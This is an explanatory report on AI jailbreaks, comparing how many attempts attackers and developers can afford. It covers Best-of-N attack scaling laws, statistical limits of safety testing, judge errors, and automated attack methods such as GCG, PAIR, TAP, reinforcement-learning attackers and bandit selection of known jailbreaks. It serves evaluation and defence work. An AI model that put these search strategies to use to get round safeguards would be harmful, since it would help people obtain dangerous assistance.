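# Asymmetric iteration budgets between jailbreakers and model developers

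## What is a jailbreak, and what can each side afford to try?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for making a bomb. It does this by rewording the request, disguising it or surrounding it with other material. The models discussed here are large language models, which write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Jailbreaks are about as old as these chatbots. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that one dating from ChatGPT's launch worked on almost any forbidden question.

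Developers have since made their systems much harder to break, but someone looking for a jailbreak can still send thousands of prompts, quickly and cheaply, and stop at the first that works. Developers test for a limited time before release and afterwards fix the weaknesses they happen to notice.

In a harmless example, a newspaper configures its crossword assistant to give hints but never solutions. A reader asks for seven across, and the assistant refuses. The reader then asks it to play an editor proofreading tomorrow's solutions page, and it gives the answer. The model had two conflicting instructions, to play along with the user and to keep the answers back, and it followed the wrong one. The reader didn't need a stolen password or a conventional software bug. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies this as "competing objectives".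 Its other main category is "mismatched generalization", in which the input is too unusual to be covered by the examples used in safety training, for example because it is in a rarer language, but the model still understands it.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. For example, a line hidden in an email might direct an assistant that is summarising the user's inbox to forward the other messages to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attacker is working against, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" for planted text and "direct prompt injection" for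 a user who overrides the operator's instructions, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

### One answer or a reusable method

A single forbidden answer may be of little use to an attacker. Most ways of causing serious harm involve many questions over days or weeks, and someone who has to find a new trick for every question may give up. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because it is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

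Definitions of "most" vary. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter. It requires a simple procedure that turns any question into an input to which the model responds just as it would with no restrictions. Developers also classify jailbreaks that fall short of these thresholds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which concerns the safeguards on the company's Claude Fable 5 model, separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock only things the company blocks out of caution, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones. A headline saying that someone has "jailbroken" a model could refer to any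 of these.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a forbidden answer. ASR@N is that share when the attacker may try each request N times. It never falls as N grows, but how steeply it rises matters a great deal. A person, or more often another model, must also judge whether an answer actually helps. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give).

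The same paper models how a universal jailbreak changes the time an attacker needs. If someone could get through Q useful requests a day with an unguarded model, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the total time spent getting around the safeguards. If every request needs its own jailbreak, E(r) keeps growing. At an hour each, fifty requests take fifty extra hours. If a universal jailbreak takes twenty hours to find, E(r) rises to twenty hours and then roughly levels off. For someone who copies the method from a forum, E(r) starts near zero.

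### The layers in the way

Safety training, the innermost layer, changes the model itself so that it refuses harmful requests. Many developers also put safeguard classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that read the user's input, the main model's output or both, and block what they classify as harmful. Anthropic trains such classifiers from plain-language rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain restricted chemicals. Anthropic also describes steering the model's reply instead of blocking it, by adding hidden instructions when a classifier flags a likely attempt to get spam or malware.

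The outermost layer responds to users' behaviour over time. A classifier normally judges one exchange, while batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts, such as a long run of blocked requests or a thousand near-identical prompts. Developers usually respond to these patterns with some form of account enforcement. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper suspends an account temporarily, then warns the user, then bans the account, and in serious cases has a human review the record and report the user to the authorities. Identity checks make bans more effective by making it harder for a banned user to open another account.

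A jailbreak has to get past all of these layers. Stacking them helps, but less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. Suppose safety training fails on one attack in ten and a classifier also fails on one in ten. If the failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets through both. If the same odd inputs fool both models, the figure could be as high as one in ten. NIST warns about this kind of correlated failure.

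Developers look for weaknesses by red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system. Their own staff, contractors and government institutes do this work, and bounty programmes pay outsiders for what they find. The check that takes the fewest resources is a static test, which runs a fixed list of attacks from an existing collection. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for a particular defence. Timm and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the method changes in response to the target's outputs. Using an AI model to write the prompts does not by itself make an attack adaptive.

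### The iteration budget

A side's iteration budget is the number of tries it can make, given how much each try costs, how long it takes and how much information it returns.

Money and time limit how many tries an attacker gets. An attacker with M dollars and T hours, making tries one after another that each cost c dollars and take t hours, gets at most the smaller of M/c and T/t. In an invented example, someone with $100 and a free weekend runs a script that sends a prompt every ten seconds at a cent each. The weekend is long enough for about 17,000 tries, but the money runs out at 10,000. The same person typing by hand for twenty waking hours, at two minutes a try, manages 600. Real costs vary greatly with the model and the method.

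Researchers measure the resources an attack uses in different ways. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, counts tokens, the word fragments that models process and that services bill for, including those used by any helper model that writes the attacks. A ban causes attackers delay and trouble, so Clymer and colleagues convert it into hours. Their red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the evaluators add a time penalty to the hours they worked.

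Some researchers deliberately ignore attackers' budgets. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plentiful computing power, as security researchers conventionally do, because they want to know whether a defence holds at all, not how much work it takes to break. This is a sound way to find out whether a defence has a flaw, but it is less helpful for deciding who can exploit it. A defence that a month of expert effort can break may still stop someone with $100 and a weekend.

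### What comes back from a try

The fourth part of the budget, the information an attacker gets from each try, can matter more than the other three, because ten thousand tries help little if each one reveals almost nothing. This information depends mainly on the attacker's access.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights ("white-box") | The model's parameters and internal states | Calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards complying, or retrain the model to stop refusing |
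| Output scores ("grey-box") | The probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Notice small improvements even while the model still refuses |
| Text only ("black-box") | The reply | Judge how close a refusal came to an answer, then revise the prompt |
| Blocked or not | One bit | Learn only which side of the line an input fell on |

The access labels are not quite standard. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) treats output scores as grey-box access, while Nasr and colleagues count them as a richer form of black-box access. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses black-box to mean access to text only.

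The yes-or-no reply in the bottom row carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. If p is the chance that a try gets through, the average information per try is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, where the classifier blocks 99 tries in 100, and zero if the classifier blocks everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes this as the core difficulty of attacking a strong classifier, because when every version of an attack fails, the attacker cannot tell whether the latest change improved it.

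How a company releases its model also affects how much an attacker can try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range from apps, through programming interfaces that let a customer's software send requests (and sometimes let customers retrain the model), to weights that anyone can download. An app mostly restricts people to typing, whereas a programming interface lets a script send the requests. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the company can no longer meter their use. Downloaded weights can also help against closed models, because attacks sometimes transfer from one model to another. An attacker can practise on an open model, with full access and nobody watching, and use only the last few tries on the real target.

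### Why the budgets are unequal

An attacker needs only one success, while the developer has to block every harmful request, in every language and disguise. For a long project, that success has to be a dependable method rather than a single lucky answer. Even then, the attacker can stop searching once they find one, while the developer has to keep searching more or less indefinitely.

The attacker also moves after the developer, who has to commit to a defence by guessing what people will try before they can study the released system. NIST cautions that evaluations capture one moment and may underestimate attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Clymer and colleagues point out that the pool of people trying also grows enormously on release day, and many of them mean no harm but publish what they find. If a thousand hobbyists make fifty tries each, a malicious user who reads the right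 forum benefits from 50,000 tries without making any. Timm and colleagues drew most of the techniques for their tests from such public sources, including chat servers and code repositories where people post and refine methods.

A failed attempt takes the attacker a few seconds, costs perhaps a cent, and at worst loses them an account. FAR.AI's announcement of its tests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the weakest comparable model limits how much a developer's safeguards protect the public.

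A developer has to avoid both missing attacks and blocking harmless requests. If a service handles ten million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it refuses 10,000 of them daily. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these errors. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attack that gets slightly past the blocking threshold still obtains only harmless material. A wider margin annoys more ordinary users. The developer also has to test again after each repair, because a change that stops one attack may block legitimate work or weaken another defense. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to stop a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, the fix also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

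### What the developer has on its side

A developer that runs its own service has all of an attacker's ten thousand tries in its logs, so the persistence that makes the attack work can also reveal it. The UK AI Security Institute tested on accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account closed. Whether an attacker can keep failing with little consequence therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone reads the logs and how hard it is to come back under another name.

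The developer can change the system at any time without telling anyone. In a post on grading the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic says that its classifiers may change as it learns from real use. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A prompt that works on Monday may therefore fail on Tuesday. Timm and colleagues expect providers to patch prompts that circulate word for word, but they find that the underlying trick often still works in a new form, which limits the developer's advantage.

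A company that trains leading models has far more computing power than nearly anyone attacking them, and white-box access to its own model. It can run the searches in the top row of the table, while outsiders are limited to the bottom two. It can also pay for other people's attempts through bounties or, in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, by buying jailbreaks on the black market.

The developer can also shrink the attacker's budget directly. Hiding output scores reduces what the attacker learns from each try, query limits reduce the number of tries, and identity checks make a lost account harder to replace. NIST lists all of these as defences but warns that restrictions on use can also hinder legitimate users. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up most of these advantages, because it can no longer monitor what people do with their copies, close their accounts, or make them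 install a fix.

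## How fast does success grow with the number of attempts?

The value of a large iteration budget depends on how quickly extra tries produce successes. In the simplest case, an attacker wants one particular forbidden answer, every try has the same chance p of getting it, and the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

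*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the attacker's chance of success for p = 0.01. It is 1% with one try, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 400. The model is equally safe on every try. A tester who asks once will almost always see a refusal, even though an attacker who asks 400 times will almost always get the answer.

If each try independently has a small probability p of success, it takes about 1/p tries to reach a 63% chance of at least one success and about 3/p to reach 95%. Someone who can buy 10,000 tries for $100 therefore has a 63% chance of getting an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries, unless the account is closed first.

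The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. Attackers who revise their prompts based on the replies follow a different curve, and their successes tend to come early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that successful attacks on Anthropic's recent models usually took only one or two revisions.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

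Hughes, Price and colleagues (December 2024) tested unguided attempts on a large scale in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their method makes random surface changes to a harmful request, such as odd capitalisation, and sends the result. Another model grades the reply, and the process repeats until a reply is harmful or the budget of N attempts runs out. The method needs only text access and does not optimise its changes or learn from refusals.

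The researchers tried up to 10,000 altered versions of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When the researchers sent each request once and unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. With 100 altered tries per request, the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 41%. People checked the flagged answers and counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

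Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even resending an unaltered request sometimes works. Surface changes to the request add more randomness. On three leading models, 500 altered attempts succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 unaltered ones.

When the researchers resent successful text prompts, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time on average. Each new question also needs its own search. A reusable jailbreak can shorten those searches, even if it is weak by itself. One opening text worked on only 6.3% of requests when used alone on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

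Across models, success grew roughly as a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a·N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share that still fail, so every tenfold increase in tries multiplies that share by the same factor, about one half when b = 0.3. This decline is much slower than in the example with p = 0.01, where going from 90 tries to 400 cut the chance of failure from 40% to 2%.

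The regularity helps with forecasting. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 1,000 text attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and were too low for the models that were easiest to break.

### What newer models and defences have changed

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer models have not always been more resistant. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave Best-of-N 100 tries on each of 200 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 54.5% of the requests against GPT-4o, compared with 92% against gpt-oss-20b and 71% against gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released later. A single automated judge decided which attempts succeeded, so these figures may be too high, although the GPT-4o figure is close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues reached at 100 tries with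 human checking.

The same experiments show why a success rate means little without the number of attempts. TAP, a rival method, uses a helper model to rewrite prompts based on the target's replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five tries (60.5% against 43.5% for Best-of-N), but Best-of-N was ahead after 100 (96% against 91.5%). A developer who tested only five tries would not have seen that Best-of-N becomes the more successful attack with more attempts.

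The leading closed models of 2026 seem much harder to break by disguising the text. Franco tried each of six fixed disguises once on each of 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Six tries therefore broke at most about 1% of the requests on the first model and 0.2% on the second. This wasn't a Best-of-N experiment, so the results show that the success rate starts very low, but not how high it would be after 10,000 random variations.

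Defences have lowered the curve to different degrees. With circuit breakers, safety training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, Best-of-N's success rate was 52% after 10,000 tries, compared with 94% on a similar Llama model without them. The NeurIPS 2025 version of Hughes and colleagues' paper adds that Best-of-N also works on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Safeguard classifiers are a bigger obstacle. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) do not get past current production classifiers, and random search makes little progress when nearly every try is blocked.

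### Why the average follows a power law

The average over 159 requests follows a power law, even though the chance of failure for any single request is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalysed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each request follows its own exponential. The average behaves differently because some requests are far harder than others.

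Suppose a third of the requests have a success chance of one in 10 per try, a third have one in 1,000 and a third have one in 100,000. After 100 tries, nearly all the requests in the first group have succeeded but few in the other two have, so the attack success rate (ASR) is about 37%. After 10,000 tries, nearly all the requests in the second group have succeeded too, and the ASR is about 70%. Most of the successes in each group come within a fairly narrow range of tries, but reaching the next group's range takes a hundred times as many. Applying the formula for a single request to the average chance (about 3.4%) would wrongly predict an ASR of 97% after 100 tries.

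If difficulty varies smoothly across requests, those that have not succeeded after N tries are mostly those whose chance of success per try, p, is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a chance below x is proportional to x^b, the share that has not succeeded after N tries is roughly proportional to (1/N)^b, which is the power law N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success chances near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b. They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

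This also explains an exception in the original data. The failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded against this model within the attempt budget. There was therefore no group of extremely hard requests to slow the average decline.

The same requests tend to be hard across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries they took and found that the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. The model with circuit breakers correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects against a somewhat different set of requests.

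### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Running 10,000 tries on every request is expensive, so testers would like to run 100 and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER that does this by assuming a particular spread of difficulty. They take the success chances to follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is

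p^(α − 1)·(1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β)

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A small α means many requests have a success chance very close to zero, and a large β means few have a high one.

A request with chance p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor just replaces β with β + N, so the average over all requests has an exact answer:

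share surviving = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N the second bracket is very close to N^(−α). That gives the SABER formula:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the average chance of success on one try is α/(α + β), or about 9%, and the constant Γ(3.3)/Γ(3) is about 1.34. At 100 tries, N^(−0.3) is about 0.25, so two thirds of the requests have succeeded at least once. At 10,000 tries, N^(−0.3) is about 0.063, and the ASR is about 92%. The table compares this with a model on which every request has the same 9% chance, and uses the exact expression because the approximation is inaccurate at very small N.

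| Tries per request | ASR if chances vary (α = 0.3, β = 3) | ASR if every request has a 9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 83% | Practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 92% | Practically 100% |

A test with one try per request could not tell these two models apart. On the first, the last few requests are also very expensive for the attacker. Reaching 99% would take about 12 million tries per request. A smaller α makes growth at large N slower still. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

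To use the method, a tester makes n tries on each request, counts the successes, finds the α and β that best explain the counts, and extrapolates. The version that worked best starts from the success rate actually measured at n tries and uses only α to project it forward:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two automated judges. It used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate at face value, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail.

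For Best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate after 1,000 tries was 92.6% under one judge. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method predicted 77.2%. SABER's worst result came under the other judge, where its prediction was about six points too low. These errors are small enough for planning, but the test covered only a tenfold extrapolation, and a fitted α holds only for the attack, model, judge and set of requests it was fitted to.

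### When growth turns exponential

The average failure rate can keep following a power law only if there are always harder requests, with chances of success ever closer to zero. If every request has at least some minimum chance p_min of succeeding on each try, the average failure rate falls exponentially after a few times 1/p_min tries. For example, if p_min is one in 1,000, the chance that all 5,000 tries fail is less than 1% even for the hardest request.

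Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report this change in experiments on Llama and OLMo models. When they sampled repeated answers to plain harmful requests, the share still standing fell as a power law. When they added text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply, the share fell as

C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants and the last factor is the exponential part. In their explanation, a weak attack leaves some cases arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, so μ is zero. A strong attack leaves some chance of an unsafe answer even in the safest cases, so μ is positive. Llama 3.2 3B changed to exponential growth under attack, while a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 kept to the power law.

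Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponential phase may come from the list of requests rather than from the model. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once all the others have succeeded, the curve is that request's exponential. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of a 400-request list, the break came later for larger subsets, as expected if the list's length were responsible. This could also explain the contrast Halder and colleagues found, because a strong attack raises every request's chance of success, including the hardest one's, and so brings the break within the number of tries the researchers could make.

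Biroli also disputes the power law. In his model, each request has a barrier equal to minus the logarithm of its average chance of success, and the barriers follow a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises with N instead of staying fixed. In one of the small Qwen models he tested, it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 within a thousand.

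Biroli fitted both models to 100 tries and used them to predict results for up to 10,000. His model's predictions of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another. The Qwen models are open-weight, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the tries added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which outsiders can't do to a closed model. The smaller error may not carry over to the largest systems, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate a straight line to 100 times as many tries.

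The argument hardly matters to an attacker with one question in mind, because a single request follows its own exponential curve regardless of the average. It matters more to testers, who may have to extrapolate from limited data. If the exponent does drift upwards, a power law fitted to a small budget of attempts will make the model look safer than it is. Extrapolating the exponential end of the curve for a short list of requests will make the model look less safe than it is, because a longer list would contain harder requests.

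### What a clean test leaves open

A developer often has no successful attacks to fit a curve to. Suppose n independent tests all end in refusals, and let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that would produce n straight refusals 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a successful jailbreak, the probability of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as 0.0003, and a million attempts at that rate would produce about 300 successes. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one expected success per million attempts would take about three million tests without a success.

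Developers can miss a real weakness simply because they make far fewer attempts than the public. If a model fails once in 100,000 tries, 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of finding the failure. A million tries by the public would produce about ten failures, and almost certainly at least one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that behaviour almost impossible to see in testing will occur with some regularity after release.

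The 10,000 tests also have to be independent tries at the thing the developer cares about. If they consist of 100 tries at each of 100 requests, the limit for any single request is 3/100, or 3%. An attacker who wanted an answer to only one of those requests could need as few as about 100 tries.

Developers can learn more from each test prompt than whether the model refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability the model assigned to a harmful answer, even when it would almost always refuse. They fitted a line to how risk rose across the ten highest-risk prompts in a small test, then extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is a wide margin, but knowing only that a test produced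 no harmful answers gives no estimate. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific sentence or keyword, because the full range of harmful answers is much harder to measure.

Both the 3/n rule and these forecasts assume that attackers draw their prompts from the same distribution as the testers. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real adversaries may adapt. The assumption usually makes a model look safer than it is, because attackers don't draw at random. They drop what fails, copy what works and look for kinds of prompt that the testers never considered. Suppose that after 10,000 clean tests, 1% of a million public tries use a trick that was missing from the tests, and that the trick works one time in ten. It produces 1,000 successes, more than three times the upper limit of 300 that the 3/n rule gives. A developer can offset some of this by testing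 with much stronger attacks than most people will use, but it can't test tricks that nobody has invented yet.

### False successes add up too

More tries also create more chances for the judge to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If the judge does this with probability f, and its errors are independent, it records at least one false success in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge with a 1% error rate and a budget of 50 tries would report successful jailbreaks for 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

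In their own experiment, they sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times without changes, and the measured success rate varied widely with the judge. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and a language model applying written criteria found one for 50%. One author's informal reading of the answers suggested about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

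Biroli had people check 500 answers without knowing how the automated judges had scored them. Only 14% of the answers flagged by the more lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one. The lenient judge may also have distorted the shape of his curves. If a judge wrongly flags harmless answers at a constant rate, every request has a minimum chance of counting as broken, which is the condition for exponential growth. On one Qwen model, the curve turned exponential at about 100 tries under the lenient judge but had not done so by 10,000 under the stricter one.

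Human checking removes false successes but can make the measured success rate too low. Best-of-N stops working on a request as soon as its judge reports a success. If a person later rejects that success, the request counts as unbroken even though it never got its remaining tries. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why their curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at large N. Franco used a panel of five judge models and required four to agree. The panel confirmed 94% of the successes flagged in one set of attacks but only 15.5% in another, so no single correction factor would work for older results.

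### A lower curve with the same slope

A defence can make a model look much safer in a small test but make little difference to a persistent attacker. In the earlier example with α = 0.3 and β = 3, suppose new safety training cuts every request's success chance to a tenth. The ASR falls from 9% to 0.9% at one try, but only from 92% to about 83% at 10,000 tries. The attacker can get back to 92% by making ten times as many tries, because the defence shifts the curve without changing its slope.

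The Best-of-N data somewhat fit this pattern, as Hughes and colleagues found that the slope b was similar for many models while the starting level varied a lot. A shift can still be useful. If an attacker needs ten times as many tries, the bill and the number of failures in the logs also grow tenfold, and with enough shifts the search may cost more than the answer is worth.

In Biroli's model, too, raising the average barrier only rescales the number of tries, while changing the spread of the barriers changes the curve's shape. For the same average, a wider spread makes a model easier to break with a few tries and harder to break completely with many, because a few requests have barriers far above the rest. An average success rate weights every request equally, so it can't show whether those few are the dangerous ones. A developer would want the highest barriers on requests for help with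 biological weapons and could accept lower ones on requests for insulting poems.

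## How far has the search for jailbreaks been automated?

Best-of-N changes a request at random, without using earlier replies to choose the next change. Most other automated attacks repeat a loop in which a program proposes a prompt, sends it to the target model, scores the reply and updates what it will propose next. The loop runs without supervision. The methods differ mainly in how they update, which determines how much access to the target they need.

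### What each kind of search learns from

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, needs the most access, since only someone with the model's weights can run it. It adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request and edits the string until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would alter the output, to find promising replacements for each token, then tests some of them and keeps the best. The resulting strings are often gibberish, and *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters can detect them by measuring how improbable the text is.

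PAIR and TAP, also from 2023, need only the target model's text output. In PAIR, a second language model writes a prompt, receives the target's refusal and revises the prompt. TAP develops several versions at once as branches of a tree and drops the branches that score badly. Both methods store what they have learned as text in the attacker model's input, without changing the attacker model itself.

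Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, making it more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tested how much this helps when every method gets 120 tries per request. An attacker model that wrote 120 fresh prompts without learning from the replies succeeded on 55.9% of HarmBench requests, averaged over four target models. Adjusting a small set of added weights after each batch raised this to 72.4%. PAIR and TAP averaged about 14% and 15%.

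Those last two figures are surprisingly low, since He and colleagues' TAP attack succeeded on 91.5% of requests against a small Llama model within 100 tries. Hu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and a model that small may be poor at working out from a refusal what to change. It can use up many tries refining a bad idea, whereas fresh prompts at least give it new ideas.

Reinforcement learning also breaks down if every try fails, because there is nothing to reward. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, studied this problem with prompt injections. Their attacker makes K tries at each task and learns from the difference between those that worked and those that did not. If each try succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure to compare is

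1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight tries, this is about 99% if s is 0.5, but only 0.08% if s is 0.0001. When Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded. They next trained it against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Leaving out the Luna stage cut the Terra figure to 1.6%, because the attacker again had almost no successes to learn from. The fully trained attacker also reached 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, which it had not trained against.

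The UK AI Security Institute similarly worked from easy to hard targets when attacking classifiers that reveal only whether they blocked an input.

### Choosing among known jailbreaks

An attacker can also skip writing prompts and let a program choose from jailbreaks that other people have published. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The program starts with equal odds of picking each of 70 known jailbreaks. It tries one on each harmful question and adjusts the odds according to whether the jailbreak worked. Learning from about 9,000 practice questions takes about 9,000 queries, while trying every jailbreak on every question would take more than 630,000.

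With five picks per question, the best version succeeded on an average of 97% of new questions across 15 open-weight models. Many of those questions were easy, since the models gave harmful answers to 44% of them without a jailbreak. The learning mattered more on resistant models. One jailbreak averaged 73% across the 15 models but only 6% on gpt-oss-20b. The program reached 49% on that model with a single pick per question, because it had learned that a different, less obvious choice worked better there.

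The evidence on closed models is much more limited. Shukla and colleagues used the odds their program had learned on a small Llama model to attack Grok, and 21% of the attacks succeeded. They call this test preliminary, and the results varied with the model's settings and the time of day.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

More capable language models should write better attacks, but they may also be better at recognising them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured both effects with more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They first retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing, so that they could compare the models' skill at attacking rather than their willingness. The attackers used PAIR, TAP and two other methods against 29 targets, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The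 team measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success against a target fell as the target's score rose, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The median trend across targets was

logit(ASR) ≈ 1.73·δ − 0.79, where δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

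Here logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)), which turns a percentage into a number that can take any value. By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam would succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%. The figure drops to 31% against a target that also scores 60%, and to 8% against one that scores 80%.

If both sides can use the best models, δ is zero and the attacker still succeeds on 31% of requests within 25 tries. The formula gives the same 31% however capable the two models become, so shared progress doesn't make the target safer.

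A deployed model also stays the same while attackers can switch to each new release. If an attacker replaces a model that scores 60% with one that scores 80%, the attacker's success against a target that scores 80% rises from 8% to 31%. Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

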